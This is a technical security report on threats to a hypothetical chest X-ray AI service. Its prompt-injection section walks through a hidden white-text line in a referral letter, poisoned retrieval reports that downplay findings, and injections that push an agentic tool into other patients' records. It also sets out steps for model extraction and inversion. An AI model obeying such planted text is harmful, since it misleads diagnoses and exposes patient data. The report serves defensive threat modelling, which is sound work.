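A criminal uses an image generator to add a convincing tumour to a healthy patient's scan, and both the model and the radiologist report cancer. They have read the image correctly, but the patient has no tumour. This is forgery, and it falls outside the definition of an adversarial input because the altered image no longer shows the patient's true condition. Making the model more robust would not help, since any competent reader should report a tumour that the image plainly shows. The hospital instead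 needs a way to prove that the image came unaltered from the scanner.

In practice the boundary is unclear. In Pal and colleagues' test on many diseases, the clinician read about a quarter of the altered images differently, so some of those may have been forgeries by this standard. Jia and Liao designed their ECG changes to look like real heart activity, because clinicians tend to dismiss ordinary noise as a technical fault.

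A scan that is poor by accident can do as much damage as an adversarial input. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested foundation models on 40 kinds of image alteration, none of them designed by an attacker. On questions about medical images, the medical models' performance dropped by less than 20%, while the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model, dropped by 54%. Blur and poor contrast can do more harm than random noise because they alter the whole image in a consistent way. The manufacturer should treat bad scans as a safety problem first, and also as a security problem if someone can produce them on purpose, such as a technician who underexposes an X-ray to hide a finding.

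Finlayson and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurer that pays for skin surgery only if its model confirms the diagnosis. To get paid, a dermatologist alters photographs of borderline moles until the model confirms it. An altered photograph that looks the same to a human expert is an adversarial input, even though the dermatologist is authorised to submit it. Painting a melanoma into the photograph would be forgery rather than an adversarial input.

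Clinicians can have a financial motive to cheat. As evidence, Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 medical professionals, over fraud that cost $1.6 billion. They do not present it as an example of anyone fooling a model. There is less incentive to cheat with the X-ray service, because its flags affect the order of a queue but not what anyone gets paid.

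*ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on heart monitoring that changes the order in which events reach the monitor without altering any signal. Because the monitor adjusts its decision thresholds as doctors confirm earlier diagnoses, the same recordings, model outputs and diagnoses lead to different decisions when their order changes. The perturbation δ is zero for each recording, so the attack fits the definition only if the input is the whole sequence. A check on individual recordings would miss the attack, and signed timestamps would be a better defence.

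### Why not just change the result?

An attacker who can alter an X-ray on its way to the model may also be able to delete the model's flag on its way back. Deleting the flag works every time and requires no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of machine learning. If an attacker can do this, focusing on adversarial inputs distracts from the simpler attack.

The objection holds for an intruder who controls a hospital's network when the service returns unsigned results, and for anyone who can edit the results store or the threshold. Against these attackers, the manufacturer would gain more by signing results than by strengthening the model.

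Some attackers control a model's input but not its output, so they can influence the result only by altering the image. For example, a dermatologist may own the camera while the model runs on an insurer's computers. A patient who sends in a photograph for a remote consultation is in the same position, as is a company that supplies software for a scanner.

An altered image is harder for an investigator to detect than a deleted flag. A deleted flag conflicts with the model's log, and running the model on the image again would bring the flag back. If the image itself was altered, the low score is the model's real output, so it matches the log and comes back on every rerun. The investigator would have to compare the image with the scanner's original to find the change.

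A dishonest clinician could more simply submit another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues argue that software could catch this by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones, since X-rays and retinal photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarially altered image would pass that check because the patient's anatomy stays intact.

One proposal is for scanners to store a hash of each image as soon as they make it. This would expose any later change to the file, including most forgeries. It would not expose a patch on the lens, because the patch is already in the picture when the camera calculates the hash. If the X-ray service checked the scanner's signature on each image and signed its own results, an attacker would have to act before the scanner signed, through its software, its operator or something placed in front of the detector. Far fewer people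 could do that, and strengthening the model is mainly a defence against them.

### Adversarial training

The best-known way to strengthen a model is to train it on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, which chooses the weights that make the average (E) of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of images with PGD during training and trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels.

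On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried with full access to it, and 64% under attacks made using a substitute model. Those were large improvements in 2017, but a collapsed-lung detector that failed on half of the altered images would still be easy to fool.

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of changes the developer allowed during training. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail against a patch. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also isn't guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it had. They also found that robust models had to be considerably larger. When Pal and colleagues altered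 75% of the images used to train a chest X-ray model, its AUROC under their redrawing attack rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 for the original model on unaltered images.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that it cut the success of evasion attacks on a skin-lesion model by 58% and accuracy on unaltered inputs by 12%. This is weak evidence, since their main experiment was about poisoning and some of their accuracy figures conflict. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced their model's errors on unaltered images of handwritten digits.

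Even a small loss of accuracy would matter in the X-ray service. If adversarial training lowered sensitivity from 95% to 90%, the service would miss two more collapsed lungs a day, or 730 a year. An attacker would have to hide every case for about 19 days to cause as many additional misses. The manufacturer would be accepting a definite loss to protect against an attack that might never happen, so it should measure the loss on its own images before deciding whether to use adversarial training.

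### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the original cannot overturn it. For a model with two possible answers, the guarantee covers any change whose total length is less than

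R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The total length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and 99% of the copies agree. Then R is about 0.58. The attack in the linear example changes 50,176 pixels by only one brightness step (1/255) each, but its total length is 224/255, or about 0.88, so the guarantee would not cover it. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide the faint line at the edge of a partly collapsed lung.

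Dietrich and McShannon mention that such guarantees lower accuracy and require more computing. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, the X-ray service would run its model two million times a day instead of 2,000. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so a model can be certified on an image where it misses a collapsed lung. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* found that few studies of heart models offer guarantees or test the models under attack.

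### Input checks

A manufacturer can try to clean or screen the images without changing the model. Dietrich and McShannon's simplest filter, a slight blur followed by a step that smooths out isolated pixels, recovered about 36% of the overlap lost to the speckle attack and barely reduced performance on ordinary images. None of their three defences clearly helped against an attack that altered the image's texture, although 31 images were too few to rule out a benefit. On chest X-rays, blurring and JPEG compression raised AUROC under Pal and colleagues' attack by at most about 0.02.

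Ma and colleagues screened inputs with detectors trained on the model's internal activations, and the best achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on every attack they tried. They thought medical attacks were easy to detect because the changes spread far beyond the diseased area. A later attack method, *LatAtk*, concentrates its changes on that area, which may make them harder to detect. Ma and colleagues' attackers were not trying to avoid the detectors, and Dietrich and McShannon's did not know about the filters. An attacker who knows about a detector or filter can account for it when calculating δ, so a manufacturer should count on less protection than these figures suggest.

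False alarms also limit screening. If a detector wrongly marked 1% of ordinary images as suspicious, the X-ray service would get 20 false alarms a day and probably see no real attacks for years. The service should send suspicious images to a radiologist promptly. If it rejected them or left them unflagged, an attacker could delay a patient's diagnosis just by triggering the detector.

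## Prompt injection and poisoned retrieval in language-model tools

Prompt injection occurs when a language model wrongly treats text or image content as an instruction. For example, someone could type a sentence into the corner of a chest X-ray. The X-ray model cannot read the sentence and processes the letters as bright pixels, which might shift the score slightly. The planned report writer might be able to read the sentence, and might then follow it.

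### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. To draft a report, the service would send the model its standing instructions, called the system prompt (s), followed by the referral letter and any other documents (d). The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it:

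P(yₜ₊₁ | s, d, y₁, …, yₜ)

Here y₁ to yₜ are the tokens of the draft so far. The system prompt and the letter are parts of one sequence, and the same weights process both. Developers label the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

Databases have a flaw similar to prompt injection if text that a user types into a form can run as a command. Engineers fix it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. This fix is hard to apply to a language model because a referral letter is supposed to affect what the model writes. Letters often contain legitimate requests, such as to rule out a collapsed lung, so a report-writing tool can't simply ignore every request.

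A prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, whereas an attacker who wants to alter an X-ray has to calculate the changes or find them by trial and error. An adversarial image can only push the X-ray model's score up or down, but an attacker can use an injected instruction to request anything the language model is able to write or do. The definition of an adversarial input also doesn't fit text well, because it relies on a limit, ε, below which a change leaves the image's meaning intact, and adding the word "no" to a letter can reverse its meaning.

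### Injection, jailbreaks and poisoned documents

Many medical tools look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The report writer might retrieve past X-rays that resemble the new one, along with their reports. This retrieval step gives an attacker another way to manipulate the tool.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in the report writer |
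|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Types instructions into the tool as its user | A hospital user tells the model to disregard its system prompt |
| Indirect injection | Puts instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else | A line in a referral letter tells the model to describe the lungs as clear |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model breaks its developer's safety rules | A user gets the model to invent medical evidence that it would normally refuse to write |
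| Retrieval poisoning | Plants false documents where the tool looks things up | A false past report describes a collapsed lung as a harmless fold of skin |

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, while a prompt injection gets it to follow instructions from an unauthorised source. One message can do both. A poisoned document needs no instructions, because a false fact is enough, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it. Unlike poisoned training data, the document does not change the model's weights. Deleting it ends the attack but does not correct drafts the model has already written.

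A patient's lie about symptoms in a letter is not prompt injection, because the model uses the letter as intended and the same lie could mislead a radiologist.

### From referral letter to draft report

Suppose a job applicant needs a clear chest X-ray for a medical check and brings the referral letter as a PDF.

1. The applicant adds a line in white text on the white page, telling any software that reads the letter to report normal lungs.
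2. Hospital staff see an ordinary letter and attach it to the examination.
3. The hospital sends the letter and the X-ray to the service over an encrypted connection. The service confirms that they came from the hospital, which is true.
4. The service extracts the text from the PDF. Extraction ignores colour, so the hidden line comes out like any other.
5. The service puts its system prompt, the letter, the image and some similar past reports into one prompt.
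6. The model follows the hidden line and drafts a fluent report of normal lungs.
7. A radiologist compares the draft with the image, then corrects it or signs it.

The X-ray model never receives the letter, so it would flag a collapsed lung as often as before, and the flag would contradict the draft. If the applicant had a small tumour instead, only the radiologist could catch the error, because the X-ray model doesn't look for tumours.

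The letter crosses two trust boundaries, one between the hospital and the service and another inside the service, where its text enters the prompt. A team that identified only the first boundary would probably secure the connection and miss this attack.

### Experiments with hostile prompts

Besides the poisoned fine-tuning described earlier, Yang and colleagues tested an attack that needs no access to training. They added malicious instructions to the prompts for several language models, then gave the models 200 summaries of real hospital notes. The instructions were to argue against COVID-19 vaccination, to add two drugs that are dangerous together, or to order unnecessary scans.

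| Model | Recommends the vaccine, before and after | Recommends the drug pair, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4.0% | 0.5% → 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 6.5% | 1.0% → 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 86.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% → 11.9% | 2.5% → 11.4% |

On GPT-4o, the prompt attack worked about as well as the poisoned fine-tuning. PMC-Llama, a medical model, resisted the drug instruction best, but only because it followed all instructions poorly. The newer models were no safer than the older ones, and Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models. Manufacturers should therefore not assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack.

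Yang and colleagues call this prompt injection, but their attacker controlled the hidden prompt that the tool's operator is supposed to write, so the models were obeying their apparent operator. The experiment shows how much damage someone could do by editing the X-ray service's system prompt, which the manufacturer should protect as carefully as the weights. It didn't measure how often a model would obey an instruction in a patient's letter. The chatbot test described earlier, with hostile emails, is closer to that case, though it wasn't medical.

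### Experiments with poisoned retrieval

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tools that look up similar medical images and their reports. The attacker added 40 false image-and-text pairs, less than 1% of the library, without knowing what users would ask. The attacker changed each image slightly, by up to 16 brightness steps per pixel, so that the search software would treat it as typical of a whole group of images and return it for many different patients.

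A language model rewrote the accompanying reports. Obvious errors tend to fail because they conflict with the answering model's medical knowledge, so the rewrites exploited real clinical uncertainty. They made an urgent finding sound chronic, replaced a diagnosis with one that looks similar, or changed "immediate CT" to a follow-up in six months.

On one chest X-ray collection, a poisoned pair was the top search result for 32.6% of queries and among the top five for 75.9%. The answers were affected less, with performance falling by an average of 8.78% across five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med). When GPT-5 wrote reports for that collection, its factual consistency score was 84.9% with a clean library and either 76.9% or 84.2% with a poisoned one, depending on the search software. Without a library it scored 61.1%, so turning retrieval off would have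 lowered the score more than the attack did.

However, the average obscures the most important cases, those where the search returned a poisoned pair. On these queries, GPT-5 scored 69.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 57.8%, below the 66.1% it scored with no library.

To find out whether people could spot the false reports, Yang, Zheng and colleagues asked two medical PhD candidates to pick them out of 200 texts. When two of the texts (1%) were poisoned, the annotators' average F1 score was 0.087. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of poisoned texts found and the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, and it runs from 0 to 1. An annotator who found one of the two poisoned texts while flagging 21 would score 0.087, and so would one who found both while flagging 44. The low score partly reflects how rare the false texts were, and it rose to 0.486 when 20 were poisoned. These results are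 reasonable evidence that proofreading won't remove false reports from a library, but weak evidence about radiologists, who would have the patient's X-ray in front of them.

The size of the library also matters. If the report writer searched a full year of the service's images, 730,000 in all, 40 false pairs would be about 0.005% of them and would compete with far more genuine neighbours. An attacker would need 7,300 false pairs to reach 1%. An attacker targeting one unusual condition might need far fewer.

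Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer*, assume that the attacker cannot edit the library directly but can add false pairs through its routine updates, as a hospital feeding reports to the X-ray service could. Their most damaging attack paired images with reports that contradicted them. It lowered LLaVA-Med's F1 score for answering questions about chest X-rays from 58.0 to 47.1, while altering the images alone did no harm. The paper's abstract gives a different lowest score, 51.36, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

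Newer versions have replaced all the commercial models in these experiments, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a product built on a current model. The manufacturer would have to run such tests on its own configuration.

### When the model can act

The report writer described so far can only produce a draft. A tool is agentic if its model can plan and carry out steps, such as searching patient records, ordering a scan or messaging a ward.

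If the manufacturer lets the report writer open earlier records to compare X-rays, an attacker could hide a line in a letter instructing the model to open another patient's record and copy the contents into the draft. The attacker has no access to that record, but could reach it through the model's permissions. If the model can also place orders, the hidden line could instruct it to request a CT scan. The radiologist might see the draft only after the order has gone through, so reviewing the final text would be too late to prevent it.

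An injection can also spread if the model copies the hidden line into a patient's record. Every tool that later reads the record will receive the line too, so the attacker needs to get past the hospital's staff only once.

A language-model tool is dangerous when it reads text written by outsiders, has access to private data and can act without human approval. A tool that reads private data but can't send anything out is hard to use for data theft, and one that can place orders but reads only text written by the hospital's own staff is harder to hijack. If a product is built to process referral letters, the manufacturer can't remove the outsiders' text, so it has to restrict the tool's access to private data and its ability to act without approval.

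### Which defences help

**Least privilege** means giving the model only the access its task requires. It doesn't prevent injections, but it limits what a successful one can do, regardless of how the attacker words the instruction. The report writer needs only one patient's letter and images, and permission to save a draft. The software around the model should enforce these limits by selecting the patient rather than letting the model choose, because an attacker could override a system prompt instruction that forbids access to other records.

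**Separating trusted from untrusted text** can mean cleaning the letter and marking where it begins and ends, as in the chatbot test, where 15% of attacks still succeeded. In a stricter design, a second model with no tools reads the letter and fills in a form with the patient's age, symptoms from a fixed list and the clinical question. The report writer receives only the form. A hidden command cannot pass through a list of symptoms, although it could make the second model tick the wrong ones. The form also leaves out any unusual history that fits none of its boxes.

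Paraphrasing the input is a less dependable defence, because a good paraphrase preserves the harmful meaning of a malicious instruction. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, the success of their prompt attack fell by an average of 33% on GPT-4o but only 6% on Llama-3.3.

**Source control** limits who can add to the library. It suits a collection of clinical guidelines, which changes slowly enough for a specialist to approve each document. A library of past reports grows every day, so it is harder to check by hand. In Yang, Zheng and colleagues' tests with carefully made fakes, most automatic filters barely changed how often a poisoned pair reached the top five results. The best one compared each image with its text and reduced the figure from 75.9% to 57.9%. The manufacturer could instead limit retrieval to reports that a radiologist had signed before a cut-off date,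 and record which reports influenced each draft so that it can trace the damage later.

**Output checks** work best when they don't rely on another language model. The service could hold any draft that reports no collapsed lung when the X-ray model has flagged one. With the false-flag rate assumed earlier, this would hold about 180 correct drafts a day, but radiologists would already be reading those X-rays first. The check would miss an injection about any other condition. Asking a language model to judge the text looks much weaker. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean responses from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the figure may count only the malicious responses it caught, which would still be a very poor result.

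**Clinician review** is strong where the radiologist can compare the draft with the image. It is weaker for statements about the patient's history, which the radiologist may not have time to check, and automation bias weakens it further if the drafts are usually right. Reading the X-ray before opening the draft would help, but would take some of the time the tool is meant to save.

### A foundation model that someone else controls

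The manufacturer would probably rent the report writer's foundation model from another company and access it over the internet. That company could then control which requests the report writer refuses, how its output is formatted and which version of the model runs, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out.

An ordinary model upgrade can change medical advice without an attack. In Yang and colleagues' baseline tests, GPT-4 recommended an X-ray for 32% of patients, while its successor GPT-4o recommended one for 60%, given the same notes and prompt. If a supplier made such a change overnight, the manufacturer's test results, including its security results, would no longer describe the current product. A defence tuned to the old model might fail on the new one.

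*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such products, advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It also proposes rerunning a performance test every night. Suppose the test included 200 letters with hidden instructions, and the model normally obeyed the instructions in four of them (2%). A jump to 20 letters (10%) would be obvious the next morning, but a rise to six (3%) would look like ordinary variation.

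### FDA's discussion paper and the response

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that deals with several of these problems. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

FDA suggests judging risk by the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. A report-writing tool that gained the ability to order scans would move up a level or more in independence, even if its drafts stayed the same.

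FDA is considering an approach to premarket testing modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. According to Innolitics, one of the ten proposed benchmark elements covers whether the device stays within its intended role, and includes prompt injection. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, so a report-writing tool could not pass by rejecting every letter that contained a request. Another element, for agentic devices, includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices did not include prompt injection in its list of examples, so its inclusion here is useful, but only as a sign of what reviewers may ask about.

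The manufacturer would have to test the finished device, since results for the foundation model alone would not be enough. FDA suggests a voluntary master file to help with what the manufacturer cannot see. In it, the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures, safeguards and update plans. The manufacturer could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported.

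The idea has two problems for security. Developers have little incentive to disclose anything, as FDA acknowledges. If the file is confidential, FDA's reviewers may also learn about a weakness that the manufacturer, who has to write the threat model, never sees. A contract that gives the manufacturer the security information directly would be more useful to it.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This makes sense for prompt injection, since a radiologist cannot inspect the hidden text in a PDF or the contents of a prompt. It doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between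 the device maker and the company behind the foundation model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that similar products get similar ratings. The Chamber, whose members include both device makers and foundation model companies, also wants FDA to test specific tasks instead of general "competency". Task tests would suit the report writer if they included hostile letters as well as ordinary ones.

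Formal policy could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance came years later. Until then, the agency set policy partly through its decisions on individual products.

Those decisions may come soon for products like the report writer. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has given breakthrough status, which is not permission to sell, to two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A government spokesperson told the outlet that FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, but Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025. They may be using different definitions, because Innolitics says UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while decisions follow a fixed protocol. That design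 limits what an injected instruction could do.

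## Model theft and recovery of patient data from models

An attacker could try to steal the X-ray service's model or recover the patient records it was trained on. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices covers both in a single item, "Model inversion/stealing". A manufacturer should split that item in its threat model, because theft harms the manufacturer, inversion harms patients, and few controls help with both. Chang and colleagues similarly separate attacks on model privacy from attacks on data privacy.

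| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Access to wherever the manufacturer keeps the model file | The exact model | The manufacturer |
| Model extraction | Permission to send images and see results | An approximate copy | The manufacturer |
| Membership inference | A particular person's record and the model's response to it | Whether that record was in the training data | The patient |
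| Model inversion | The model or its outputs, sometimes with a few facts about a patient | Features of the training data, such as a rough image or a missing fact | The patient |
| Recovery of memorised records | A model that generates text or images | Copies or near-copies of training records | The patient |

Model theft can lead to attacks on patient privacy. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an extracted model can leak personal data through membership inference and inversion. Someone with a copy of the model can also test any number of records without being rate-limited or logged.

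A stolen weight file contains everything the model has retained about its patients. A copy extracted by querying the service is trained on the attacker's own images and the service's answers, so it can contain only the patient information those answers revealed, which is probably much less. Images recovered from a model can also help an attacker extract it, because they would make good queries.

### Copying the file or copying the behaviour

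Weight theft is ordinary data theft. An intruder or employee downloads the model file, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Extraction is slower and doesn't involve taking the file. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes the basic extraction procedure, which would work as follows against the X-ray service.

1. The attacker collects chest X-rays, for example from a public dataset. They don't need labels.
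2. The attacker sends some of them to the service and records which ones it flags.
3. The attacker trains a substitute model, using the flags as labels.
4. The attacker compares the substitute's answers with the service's on new images.
5. If the match is poor, the attacker sends more images, preferably ones the substitute is unsure about, and trains again.

The service has then done the labelling that the attacker would otherwise have paid radiologists to do.

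*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) lists three measures of a stolen model. Accuracy is how often the copy is right. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. Transferability concerns whether adversarial inputs made with the copy also fool the original. For *n* test images with correct labels *y*, an original model *f* and a copy *g*:

accuracy = (number of images where g(x) = y) / n

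fidelity = (number of images where g(x) = f(x)) / n

Fidelity, like accuracy, can make a bad copy look good when one answer is much more common than the other. With the false-flag rate assumed earlier, the X-ray service flags about 218 of its 2,000 daily images. A worthless copy that never flagged anything would agree with the service on 89% of images.

The number of queries an attack needs determines how practical it is. Most of the extraction studies reviewed in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) used up to 50,000 queries, or 0.01 to 1 query per image in the original model's training set. Attacks that use artificial images usually need millions.

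### Extraction experiments on medical models

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, needed only 5,000 queries to copy a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The model returned only its top answer. They queried it with frames from public ultrasound videos, then also trained the copy on frames they had not sent, using labels predicted by their own models.

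The original was 90.2% accurate and the best copy 77.0%. Another copy had the highest fidelity, at 80.3%. Raj and colleagues stress that their best copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%, but it also raised more false alarms than either. Judging by the published percentages, the test set had only about 122 images. The original was also trained on only 1,255 images, so 5,000 queries came to about four per training image. Copying a model trained on 730,000 X-rays might take many more queries.

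A model like the planned report writer took even fewer resources to imitate. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on CheXagent, a public model that writes chest X-ray reports, using 1,500 queries and no medical images. CheXagent wrote dull, repetitive reports about small photographs of everyday things, so the attacker altered the photographs until CheXagent described abnormalities in them, then trained a general-purpose model on the results.

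On one X-ray collection, the copy scored 15.6 for clinical content, up from 0.7 before the attack, while CheXagent scored 20.7. The copy reached 75% of CheXagent's score, but that score was low. The measure also compares each report with a radiologist's, so it reflects the copy's accuracy more than its similarity to CheXagent. A check that every image is a chest X-ray would probably have blocked altered photographs of mushrooms, but it would not stop an attacker who sends real images of the right kind, as Raj and colleagues did.

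A copy that is too poor to sell can still be dangerous, because an attacker can use it to prepare adversarial inputs, as in the collapsed-lung experiment described earlier. The attacker can discard failed attempts before sending anything to the real service, so the manufacturer's logs would contain only the attempts most likely to work. An attacker with a stolen weight file doesn't need to rely on the attack transferring from one model to another, because the two models are identical.

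### What slows a thief down

**Rate limits** slow extraction. An average hospital sends the X-ray service 50 images a day. If the manufacturer capped each hospital at 100, an intruder on one hospital's account could add only 50 queries a day, so 5,000 would take 100 days. An intruder with accounts at all 40 hospitals would need two and a half days.

Large-scale thieves do spread their queries in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic caught the campaigns partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, signs that a limit on each account would have missed. A manufacturer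 that signs a contract with every hospital is less exposed, because strangers cannot open thousands of accounts.

Rate limits have a bigger gap in the worked example. A hospital using the service normally receives 18,250 answers a year, about 2,000 of them flags. Someone at the hospital could train a copy of the model on these answers without sending any extra images. A contract can forbid this, but no technical limit can prevent it without also blocking normal use.

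Model theft can also be hard to detect by monitoring queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a pattern across many queries, since each one may look plausible on its own. Many defences assume that a thief's queries resemble the training data less than ordinary users' queries do, and *T2S* (2026) notes that malicious queries are hard to identify in practice. Monitoring would more easily catch a hospital account that suddenly submitted thousands of public research images than one that copied the model using results for its own patients.

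**Coarser outputs**, such as a flag instead of a score of 0.83, reveal less per query, so hiding the score is sensible if radiologists don't need it. However, Raj and colleagues copied models using only their top answers, so hiding scores will not stop a persistent attacker. They also tested three defences that distort a model's outputs to mislead a thief. None worked consistently against every attack, and when the copy got worse, the original usually did too. Shen and colleagues consider such distortion unsuitable for clinical reports, which have to be true.

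Encryption protects the weight file in storage and in transit, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. It does nothing against extraction, because the service has to give readable answers to its users.

**Watermarking** hides a mark in a model so that its owner can recognise a copy. One method is a benign backdoor: the manufacturer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. In a medical device, the manufacturer would have to show that no patient's image could trigger the unusual answers. An extracted copy may never learn the mark, because the thief's queries don't include the secret inputs. T2S is an attempt to make watermarks survive extraction. Even a perfect watermark only helps to prove ownership after the theft, and only if the manufacturer can find and query the copy. A mark of ownership would not keep forged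 data out of a model, although FDA's draft lists watermarking among possible controls against forged data that causes overfitting or bias.

### The price of openness

FDA's draft asks manufacturers to publish the class of model they use, its limitations, and the size and source of the datasets behind it. Clinicians need some of this information to judge whether a product suits their patients, but a thief could also use it to choose a similar design and similar images when copying the model.

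Disclosing the model class probably helps an attacker little. Raj and colleagues' attacker made useful copies with several designs without knowing the original's settings, although the choice of design affected the copies' accuracy. Naming a public training dataset helps more, because the attacker can use its images both as queries and as candidates for membership inference. FDA lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and patient identifiers. The X-ray manufacturer could therefore publish the number of images, the patients' ages and sexes, and the results for each scanner, while withholding the exact architecture and the flagging threshold.

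Explanations of a model's output can also help someone steal the model. A heat map that shows a radiologist which part of the lung raised the score also shows a thief how the model reached its answer, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes extraction attacks that exploit such explanations. If radiologists read X-rays better with the heat map, the manufacturer should keep it, even though it makes the model somewhat easier to steal.

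### How a model gives patients away

Membership inference works because a model tends to be more confident about records it was trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains several "shadow" models on data they control. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can learn how a model's confidence differs between those records and others, then look for the same difference in the target.

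In a membership inference attack, the attacker must already have the patient's record and learns only whether it was in the training data. How much that reveals depends on the dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which defined the attack, gives the example of a model associated with one disease, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data can reveal that the patient has the disease. Membership in the X-ray service's data would show only that someone had a chest X-ray at one of 40 hospitals.

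Model inversion runs the model backwards. With a copy of the weights, an attacker could start from a blank image and adjust it to maximise

s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the model's score for a collapsed lung, R(x) is a penalty for not looking like an X-ray, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The result would tend to resemble a typical collapsed lung, since thousands of patients share that label. Inversion is more revealing when the attacker already knows most of a record. Suppose a model predicts a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and genes. Someone who knows the patient's age, weight and actual dose could try each genetic variant and see which one best fits the dose.

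Memorisation means that a model has stored details of particular records as well as general patterns. It matters most in models that generate text or images, because they may reproduce those details. A classifier such as the X-ray model can memorise too, but it outputs only a score or a flag.

### Evidence from imaging models

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that the models most similar to the X-ray service leaked a lot of information about which patients were in their training data. Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on top of existing image models, which they left unchanged. They trained 200 classifiers for each image model, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and then measured how well an attacker could tell which patients each classifier was trained on. The table gives results for RAD-DINO, an image model made for radiology, on one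 public set of chest X-rays.

| Classifier | Diagnostic AUROC | Membership AUROC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
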